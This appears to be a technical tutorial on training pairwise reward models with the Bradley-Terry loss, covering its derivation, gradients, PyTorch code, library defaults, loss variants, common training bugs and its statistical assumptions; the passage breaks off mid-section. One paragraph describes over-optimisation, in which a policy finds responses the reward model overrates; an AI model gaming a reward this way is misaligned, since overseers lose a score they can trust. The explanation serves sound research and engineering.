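# Training pairwise reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and measuring their accuracy on held-out pairs

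## What a pairwise reward model is and what it is used for

A pairwise reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the response people preferred scores higher than the one they rejected. They then use the score in place of human judgement when asking people would be too slow or too expensive, such as when ranking dozens of candidate answers to one question or grading every answer a language model produces over weeks of training.

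Pairwise reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements to shape a language model's behaviour when nobody can write down a rule for what a good answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the instruction-following model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. The model they optimise is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are the words of a response.

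### Why developers collect comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to score each one, and they give more reliable answers, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives as the usual reason for collecting comparisons. For example, an annotator who scores explanations of why the sky is blue out of five must decide what a four means and how much a factual error weighs against a clumsy sentence, then apply the same standard to the next hundred explanations. A colleague may also score more strictly than she does. If she sees two explanations side by side, she only has to say which is better.

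The first half of that claim has better support than the second. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of judgement on German-to-English machine translations. Sixteen university students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose between two translations of the same sentence. Both groups then scored how easy their task had been, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). The average score was 5.69 for choosing and 4.8 for rating.

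However, students agreed with each other about as much when choosing as when rating. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the choices and 0.23 for the ratings. Standardising each student's ratings, to correct for strict and lenient markers, raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. The students who chose agreed more with their own earlier judgements than those who rated (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. A reward model trained on the standardised ratings also tracked translation quality more closely than one trained on the choices.

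The study covered only thirty students and some 400 pairs of translated sentences, a narrow basis for conclusions about long chatbot answers. Still, it is a reason to treat the relative ease of comparing as a modest practical advantage, not a guarantee of clean labels. Predictably, participants also found it hard to choose when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

### One pair, from annotator to policy

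Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard way to create a pair. Developers give a prompt to the instruction-following model and sample two different responses. For the question about the sky, response A might talk about sunlight bouncing off the air, while response B explains the physics of scattering in terms too advanced for a ten-year-old. A human labeller picks A, and the dataset stores the prompt with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

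The reward model usually starts as a copy of the same instruction-following model, with one linear layer on top that turns its internal state into a score. It scores A and B separately, each together with the prompt. If A's score is not clearly higher than B's, training adjusts the weights to raise A's score relative to B's. This is repeated for every other pair in the dataset.

After training, the reward model scores the policy's answers to new prompts, and the developers use the scores to select among the answers or to change the policy. The annotator's choice of A over B affects the policy only through what the reward model learned from it, which might be that answers for children should be simple or merely that shorter answers are preferred. No annotator has judged the new answers, so the results depend on how well the reward model generalises. The most common check is to keep some preference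 pairs out of training and count how often the reward model scores the chosen response strictly higher than the rejected one.

### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. Nearly all pairwise reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. For example, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

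A reward model's score can be any number, including a negative one, so the strength of a response is taken to be *e* raised to the power of its score. Dividing through by A's strength then leaves a formula that depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here *r* is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

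The loss follows by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Write Δ for the score difference, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model then gives each label the probability σ(Δ). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the thing to maximise into a thing to minimise. Averaged over *n* pairs, that is the Bradley-Terry loss:

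$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

If the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.731, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A 73% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the annotator chose B, Δ (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) is −1, the predicted probability of that choice is only 27%, and the loss is 1.313.

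| Score difference Δ | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 1.313 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |

The loss falls more and more slowly as the gap grows. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, a useful reference point for reading a training curve.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have produced the same prediction and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningless by itself as a measure of quality. The formula's main assumption about people is that one number per response is enough to describe how they choose.

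### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. This takes more computation, since with N set to 16 the system writes sixteen responses to show one. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves the same response on top. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method Lambert calls rejection sampling.

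In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Scores are commonly measured against the average for several responses to the same prompt, and those further from the average get larger adjustments. For example, if four responses score 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the first response gets a weight of +0.8 in the update and the third gets −0.8. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese language model, gives a formula of this kind for its training on agent tasks. The process repeats over thousands of batches or more. Unlike best-of-N sampling, it depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

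Both methods search for high scores, but a high score is only a prediction that people would approve. With enough search, a policy can find responses that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls. To delay it, RLHF implementations usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to that model but limits how far it can raise the score.

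### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Its best-known early use in deep reinforcement learning was in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between short clips of Atari play, fitted a reward model to the choices, and used it to train an agent. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to text summaries in 2020.

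In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe became the template for the field. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Lambert puts the reward model's training set at 33,000 prompts. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same training method, with slight differences in data collection.

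### Scalar reward models in 2026

A model that returns only a score now has two serious alternatives. The first is an ordinary program, which can check a response without a learned model if a mathematics problem has a known answer or a piece of code comes with tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making the task checkable wherever possible. A program returns the same verdict every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation whose gaps the policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so learned rewards are still useful there.

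The second alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes a judgement, often with its reasoning, before it gives a verdict. Developers often give it a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no answer is simply right or wrong, but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

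Published recipes from 2026 differ in the kinds of reward model they use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models. It uses programs to score tasks that are easy to verify and a generative reward model with rubrics for the rest, with the policy itself as the judge. GLM-5's training combines rule-based rewards and generative reward models with outcome reward models, a label that covers several training schemes. *RRC* (2026), which proposes a new way of using generative judges, still describes scalar scoring as the typical practice when reinforcement learning uses a reward model. Many leading developers do not release full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how common each arrangement is.

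The Bradley-Terry loss may also remain in use when the reward model no longer outputs a scalar. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference, for tasks that no program can check. This reward model appears to be trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

Sources disagree on whether scalar or generative reward models judge better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes generative reward models as more accurate, while Lambert finds that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. In one comparison in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.693 overall on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the generative DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 0.690. The generative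 model was better at picking the preferred response from a pair, while the scalar model was better on the best-of-N part of the test. Both models are older, so these scores do not establish which approach is better today.

Scalar reward models and generative judges are easier to compare on compute. A scalar reward model scores a response in a single pass through the network, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes that starts at 350 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. A generative judge has to write out a verdict word by word for every response. That difference alone can be enough reason for a developer to choose a scalar model for ranking a large batch of open-ended answers or filtering a dataset before training on it.

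## Training the scalar head on chosen and rejected responses

The linear layer that produces a reward model's score is called the scalar head. It replaces the layer that an ordinary language model uses to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). According to Lambert, most implementations use something like `AutoModelForSequenceClassification`, a class in Hugging Face's Transformers library for sorting texts into categories. With the number of categories set to one, the classifier's raw output is the score.

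### From text to loss

For the question about why the sky is blue, A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. The training code first applies the chat template, the conversation format that the instruction-following model was trained on. The template joins the question and a response into one string, with the question in the user's turn, the response in the assistant's turn, and markers where each turn begins and ends. The code builds one string with A and another with B. A tokeniser then splits each string into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Because the strings in a batch differ in length, it also adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and creates an attention mask with a 1 for every real token and a 0 for every padding token.

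The network processes both sequences with the same weights. At every position it produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, built their reward model on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers each. The head uses only the hidden state at the last real token. These networks work from left to right, so the last position is the only one that reflects the whole response. The head multiplies each number in that hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results, plus an optional constant *b*:

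$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

On a model of this size a linear head has 2,048 weights, next to more than a billion in the rest of the network.

The code then subtracts B's score from A's to get Δ, computes the Bradley-Terry loss, and uses backpropagation to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. An optimiser, usually AdamW, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In PyTorch the whole step takes about a dozen lines:

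```python
tokenizer.padding_side = "right"
head = torch.nn.Linear(backbone.config.hidden_size, 1)

def score(conversations):
    texts = [tokenizer.apply_chat_template(c, tokenize=False) for c in conversations]
    batch = tokenizer(texts, padding=True, add_special_tokens=False, return_tensors="pt")
    hidden = backbone(**batch).last_hidden_state
    last = batch["attention_mask"].sum(dim=1) - 1      # last real token
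    return head(hidden[torch.arange(len(texts)), last]).squeeze(-1)

delta = score(chosen) - score(rejected)
loss = -torch.nn.functional.logsigmoid(delta).mean()
loss.backward(); optimizer.step(); optimizer.zero_grad()
```

Here `backbone` is the language model without its word-prediction layer, and `chosen` and `rejected` hold the same prompts in the same order. The optimiser has to update the weights of both `backbone` and `head`. The `logsigmoid` function keeps the loss finite when the model is badly wrong. At Δ = −120, computing the sigmoid before taking its logarithm would round it to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and make the loss infinite, when the right value is 120.

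### The gradient of the loss

The gradient determines how strongly each pair pulls on the weights. It is easiest to find after rewriting the loss on one pair without the sigmoid:

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = \frac{-e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{-1}{1+e^{\Delta}} = -\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The gradient with respect to Δ is negative, so the loss falls as Δ rises, and training always pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. The size of the gradient, σ(−Δ), is the probability the model gave to the annotator preferring the rejected response.

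| Score difference Δ | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The loss gradients for the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, pushing the chosen score up and the rejected score down. For the head's weights, the gradient is −σ(−Δ) times the difference between the hidden states (chosen minus rejected), where Δ is the chosen score minus the rejected score. Anything the two states share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out, so the head learns only from their differences. The constant *b* also cancels, so this loss never changes it.

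Mislabelled pairs affect training most once the model has learned to rank similar pairs correctly. If an annotator clicks on the wrong response and the model scores the better one 2 points higher, Δ is −2 and the gradient is 0.881. A correctly labelled pair with the same gap has a gradient of 0.119, about one-seventh as large. However, no pair's gradient can exceed 1, which limits the damage from any single mistake.

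A modest share of random label errors mostly makes the model less confident. If one label in ten is wrong among pairs that the model can't distinguish from one another, the opposing gradients cancel when 0.9 × σ(−Δ) equals 0.1 × σ(Δ), which happens at a score gap of Δ = ln 9, or about 2.2. The model then correctly predicts that the annotator will choose the better response 90% of the time. This holds only while the model treats the mislabelled pairs like the others. A large network trained on the same data several times can memorise individual pairs, including their wrong labels.

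Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence on training. At Δ = 5 the gradient is below 0.007, so most of each update comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. But the gradient never reaches zero, so even when every training pair is in the right order, the model can still lower its loss by widening the score gaps. Developers therefore can't use the training loss alone to decide when to stop.

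### Epochs, learning rate and which weights to train

Lambert describes training for one epoch, a single pass through the data, as the most common practice for reward models because it avoids overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) also found one epoch better than several in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA-led study, even though one epoch took only about 53 updates, with 6,766 training pairs and 128 pairs per batch. Further epochs gave a drastically higher loss on the validation pairs and worse results on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs.

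TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and rewards, nevertheless defaults to three epochs, according to the April 2025 version of its official documentation page, *Reward Modeling*. An August 2026 mirror of the page gives the same number and lists the settings whose defaults differ from those of Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. The number of epochs is not among them, so three looks like a default for training in general, not a recommendation for reward models. Anyone using TRL should probably start with one epoch.

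Published learning rates, which set the size of each update, differ by a factor of up to a thousand:

| Setup | Weights trained | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | Base model and head | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Hugging Face, general default | Whole model | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| Hugging Face, advice for adapters | Adapters and head | About 1 × 10⁻³ | 3 |
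| Rane and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Head only | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |

Much of the spread in learning rates comes from what each setup trains. A new head or adapter starts untrained and has to change a lot, while large updates to the original weights can destroy what the language model has already learned. Model size matters too, since larger models usually need smaller learning rates. TRL's general default is at least 33 times the rates that Wang and colleagues used, and the library's example trains a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. That default was half as high, 5 × 10⁻⁵, in the April 2025 documentation. The safest course is to try several rates and compare the loss on held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues tried three rates for each version of their model.

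Training adapters instead of the whole model greatly reduces the memory the optimiser needs, which can determine whether a model fits on the available hardware. In LoRA, the most common kind, the original weights stay fixed and the optimiser trains small matrices that add a correction to them. Rane and colleagues used LoRA for their policy, which left about 4 million of 1.2 billion weights trainable.

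Training only the head takes even less compute. Rane and colleagues froze an entire language model, compressed its weights to 4 bits each, and trained only a two-layer head on 8,000 pairs. This head had about a million weights, some 500 times as many as a linear one. The resulting model ordered only 60–61% of pairs correctly, even on the training data. This may be partly because a head on a frozen network can use only the features that the network already computes. But the model was also small, and its training pairs came from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, whose labels other researchers have found noisy, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

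Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, is off by default in Hugging Face's trainer. Leaving it off makes sense here because dropout would switch off different parts of the network for each response in a pair. Some of the difference between their scores would then be random, and even identical responses would usually get different scores.

### Several responses to one prompt

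Some datasets, including InstructGPT's, contain rankings of several responses instead of single pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If the training code shuffles these pairs into the rest of the dataset, the model trains on the same response in up to eight separate updates per epoch, which is much like training on it for eight epochs. Lambert reports that this made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

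OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in the same batch and average their losses. For a prompt with *K* ranked responses, the loss is

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of pairs. The average also gives every prompt the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, which has only six pairs. Grouping saves computation as well, because the network can score each response once and reuse the result. Nine responses then take nine passes through the network, compared with 72 if the code handles every pair separately.

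TRL does not automatically group pairs that share a prompt. Its trainer takes one pair per row and by default draws the rows in random order, so a developer with ranked data has to add the grouping or keep only one or two pairs per prompt.

Another option is to model the whole ranking at once. Lambert cites the Starling models, whose reward model used Plackett-Luce, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three responses with scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the first has a 52% chance of being picked first, and the second then has a 60% chance of beating the third, so this ranking has a probability of about 31%. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

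### Centring penalties, margins and weights

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on Δ, so it does not control the overall level of the scores, which can end up far from zero. The best reward model Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

Eisenstein and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, a centring penalty that pulls the scores towards zero during training:

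$$L_{\text{centred}} = L + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\left[(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2\right]$$

Hugging Face recommends a λ of 0.01 but leaves the penalty off by default. With that λ, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would add a penalty of about 406 to a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.313, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same difference Δ and no penalty. The penalty pushes both scores in the same direction by the same amount, so it doesn't directly change Δ, which determines the main loss.

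A developer can also centre the scores after training by subtracting their average. This shifts every score by the same amount, whereas the penalty also reduces differences in score level between prompts. Neither method changes which response to a prompt scores highest, so centring doesn't improve best-of-N sampling. Centring is more useful when the developer combines the score with other rewards or wants scores for different prompts to lie in a similar range.

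Other variants use the strength of a preference. Annotators often record whether one response is slightly better or much better than the other, and the standard loss throws this away. In Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin *m* from the score difference:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

If the annotator rated the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin could be 3. A score difference of 1 would then give a loss of 2.127 and a gradient of 0.881, the same as a difference of −2 without a margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even though they are in the right order. With the margin, σ(Δ) no longer estimates the probability of the annotator's choice. TRL uses this loss if the dataset has a margin column. Lambert notes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

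Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry:

$$\ell_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

With *m* set to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", this has the same effect on the total loss as including a strong preference three times in the dataset. The three losses treat the same mistakes quite differently:

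| Score difference and labelled strength | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1, slightly better | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Δ = 1, much better | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| Δ = −3, slightly better | 3.049 | 4.018 | 3.049 |
| Δ = −3, much better | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

The scaled loss penalizes the model most when it reverses a strong preference, and it penalizes correctly ordered pairs less than the margin loss does. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may also be less affected by annotation errors, since people make more mistakes on close pairs, which get the least weight.

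### What the HelpSteer2-Preference comparison found

Wang and colleagues also compared these losses with regression, which trains the model to predict a rating for one response at a time and penalises the squared error. The data in such comparisons are usually mismatched, because regression needs ratings and the pairwise losses need preferences. Here the annotators provided both for the same responses. They rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, then said which of the two was better and by how much.

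Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, removed the 10% of pairs on which those three were far apart, and discarded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. They trained the Bradley-Terry versions twice, once directly from the Instruct model and once from a model already trained by regression to predict helpfulness.

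| Loss | Started from the base model | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When training started from the base model, the scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the standard loss and about the same as regression. The margin loss used the same information about preference strength but gained nothing overall, so that information was not enough by itself. The scaled loss scored higher than the standard loss on safety and the harder chat questions, but lower on reasoning, with 96.0 against 97.9.

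Starting from the regression model helped all three versions, perhaps because the ratings and the preferences contain partly different information. The reverse order did not help. A regression model that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored 92.2, probably because the Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5 and the ratings only from 0 to 4. The researchers reached their best result, 94.1, by extrapolation, extending the change in weights between the regression model and the scaled model by about half.

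These differences are small given how the researchers measured them. Each figure is the best of up to twelve candidates, from three learning rates and four checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), and the researchers made the final selection on RewardBench itself, which probably inflates all the scores. After publishing their first results, they learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts shared a phrase of seven or more words with a RewardBench prompt. When they removed those prompts and trained again, the best model without extrapolation scored 93.3 instead of 93.7. If such a small change to the data can move the score by 0.4 points, a lead of 1.2 points is suggestive but not decisive.

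Filtering the labels mattered about as much as choosing the loss. When the researchers kept the pairs with wide disagreement, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar ones, it fell to 92.3. Checking the labels is probably a better use of a developer's limited time than testing another loss function.

### Training faults and how they show

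Most mistakes in this procedure let training finish but produce a worse reward model, so the developer has to find them from the logged metrics. TRL logs the loss, the average Δ, the minimum, mean and maximum scores, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

**The loss stays at 0.693.** This is the loss when the two scores are equal. If Δ is exactly zero for every pair, the code is probably passing the same text twice. This can happen when it truncates long inputs and the prompt alone fills the space, so both responses are cut off entirely. If the scores barely move from their starting values, the learning rate may be too low, or the optimiser may not include the weights it is supposed to train. If the scores vary but only about half the pairs are in the right order, the labels may be scrambled. Training on twenty pairs for many epochs is a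 useful test, because a working setup should memorise them and bring the loss close to zero.

A loss well above 0.693 in the first few updates is usually harmless. A new head has random weights, so its score differences are random, and a large difference in the wrong direction raises the loss more than an equally large one in the right direction lowers it. For example, if half the pairs start at Δ = 2 and half at Δ = −2, the average loss is 1.127.

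A reward model needs one output, but classification models often have two by default. In *Training RewardTrainer*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user noticed that TRL's own example loaded GPT-2 with two outputs and asked whether it mattered. The mistake is easy to miss because PyTorch can subtract pairs of scores without raising an error. The loss then trains each output as a separate score and falls as usual. The problem appears later, when code that needs one score per response receives two. According to the August 2026 mirror of the documentation, TRL now sets the number of outputs to one when it loads a model by name. Developers who load the model themselves should still check that the output has one column.

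**The head can stay untrained when a model is trained with adapters.** Adapter libraries freeze every weight that the developer doesn't list as trainable, which can include the new head. The loss may still fall, because the adapters can learn to produce hidden states that suit the head's random weights. If the saved files then leave out the head, loading the model creates a new random one, and accuracy on held-out pairs drops to about 50%. Hugging Face strongly recommends adding `modules_to_save=["score"]` to the adapter settings, where `score` is the name of the head. Comparing the head's weights before and after training shows whether it was trained.

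**The score comes from the wrong token.** The code above finds the last real token by counting the ones in the attention mask, which only works if the padding is on the right. If a sequence of ten positions has seven real tokens and the padding is on the left, the code picks the fourth real token, so the score ignores the end of the response. With only four real tokens, it picks padding. The clearest symptom is that a response's score depends on what else is in the batch, because longer sequences add padding to the shorter ones. Scoring a response alone and then together with a much longer one tests for this. The two scores should match apart from small rounding differences.

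TRL uses the end token for padding if the tokeniser has no padding token, which can cause a related fault. Code that looks for the first padding token to find the end of the text may then stop at the end of an earlier turn in the conversation. Using the attention mask to find the end of the text avoids this.

**The end token is missing.** The head learns to compute a score from the hidden state at the token that ends the response. If the code that later scores the policy's answers omits this token, the head computes the score at an ordinary word or a full stop instead. Scores during policy training can then be erratic even though accuracy on held-out pairs looks fine, because those pairs went through the training code. It is worse if the token is missing from only one side of the training pairs, because the model can then learn to detect the token instead of judging the response, and accuracy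 will look suspiciously high. Printing the last few tokens of some chosen and rejected sequences is enough to catch both problems.

Truncating a long response also removes its end token. Rane and colleagues truncated responses at 512 tokens. TRL instead drops any pair in which either sequence is longer than 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. This keeps the end token but removes long responses from the data, so the developer should check how many pairs remain and raise the limit if there are too few.

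If training accuracy rises while held-out loss gets worse, the model is usually overfitting. This can happen before held-out accuracy changes. Suppose a model orders every training pair correctly with Δ = 1, and gets 80% of the held-out pairs right with Δ = 1 and 20% wrong with Δ = −1. If further training triples every score, the training loss falls from 0.313 to 0.049. Held-out accuracy stays at 80%, but the held-out loss rises from 0.513 to 0.649 because the model is much more confident in its mistakes. The usual remedy is to train for fewer epochs, or to save the model regularly and keep the version with the lowest held-out loss. TRL runs no held-out evaluation by default, so a developer who uses its default settings trains for three epochs without seeing whether the second and third increase the held-out loss.

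## What the Bradley-Terry loss assumes about human judgements

The Bradley-Terry loss treats each label as noisy evidence about which of two responses is better. Zhao advises reading the formula behind it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not as a claim that human values are single numbers. The quality of the approximation depends on where the noise comes from and whether the annotators agree on what "better" means.

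### From noisy annotators to the sigmoid

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from three assumptions. Each response to a prompt has a fixed utility, a number for how good it is. An annotator perceives that utility plus a personal error, which can differ from response to response, and picks the response with the higher total. With *u* for utility and *g* for the error, response A wins if

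$$u_A + g_A > u_B + g_B, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g_B - g_A < u_A - u_B$$

The third assumption is that the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution. The probability that a logistic variable falls below *d* is σ(*d*), so A wins with probability σ(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, have exactly this property. A Gumbel variable falls below *t* with probability exp(−e<sup>−t</sup>). If A's error is *t* and A's utility is higher by *d*, A wins when B's error is below *t* + *d*. Averaging over all values of *t*, and then substituting *s* = e<sup>−t</sup>, gives

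$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\,dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-s(1+e^{-d})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

In this account, an annotator who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. Real people are less consistent, like the students who contradicted their own earlier translation judgements. This is not a serious problem for the loss, because the same formula follows if the utilities are fixed and the randomness arises during each comparison.

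The assumption that the errors have the same spread everywhere is harder to defend. Annotators can probably judge a birthday message more reliably than a proof in quantum mechanics. If their errors on the proofs are twice as large, the same difference in utility produces half the difference in score. So a fitted gap of 1, which means that about 73% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response, may correspond to a small difference in quality on one prompt and a large one on another.

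Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model with Gaussian errors in 1927. It uses Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, where Bradley-Terry uses the sigmoid. The two models make nearly the same predictions for close pairs. In the table, one unit is the utility gap at which each model predicts 73.1% agreement.

| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
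| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The difference between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models matters most for surprising labels. At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 1,000 under Thurstone. An annotator's slip would therefore produce a larger gradient in a loss based on Thurstone's model. That gradient keeps growing with the size of the apparent mistake, while the Bradley-Terry gradient never exceeds 1. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley-Terry to its mathematical convenience and better fit to data. Neither model includes ties as an outcome.

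### The constant that no comparison fixes

The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 4 to every score for one prompt and subtract 9 from every score for another without changing the loss. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the same cancellation of per-prompt constants in a proof.

Suppose the two explanations of why the sky is blue score 1.2 and 0.2, and two answers to a tax question score 5.2 and 4.2. The worse tax answer scores 3 points higher than the better explanation, but no label supports that ranking. Scores of −8.8 and −9.8 for the tax answers would fit the data equally well.

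Comparisons of scores across prompts can be meaningful only because of how the network generalises. The same weights score every prompt, so a model that learns to score clear explanations higher on one topic may also do so on another. But the model can also give every tax answer a high score simply because it is about tax. The topic cancels out of the head's gradient, so the loss does not train the head to remove this preference.

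A developer who filters a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 2 might therefore keep bad tax answers and discard good science explanations. The developer can avoid this by keeping the best response to each prompt, or by measuring each score against the average for its prompt. The centring penalty helps less because it adds no information about which prompt got the better answers.

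### From 130 chatbots to thousands of responses

The Bradley-Terry model works best with a small number of competitors that meet often. Chatbot arenas, which rank language models by having people compare answers from two at a time, are close to this. Sun and colleagues cite one that ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for estimating its single score.

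In reward modelling, the competitors are individual responses, and each one usually appears in a single comparison. Ten thousand pairs therefore contain 20,000 responses, with no comparison linking one pair to another. If every response had its own free score, the best fit would put each chosen response infinitely far above its rejected partner, and a new response would have no score. Estimating *N* separate scores from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to *N* log *N*, but a preference dataset with *N* responses has only *N*/2.

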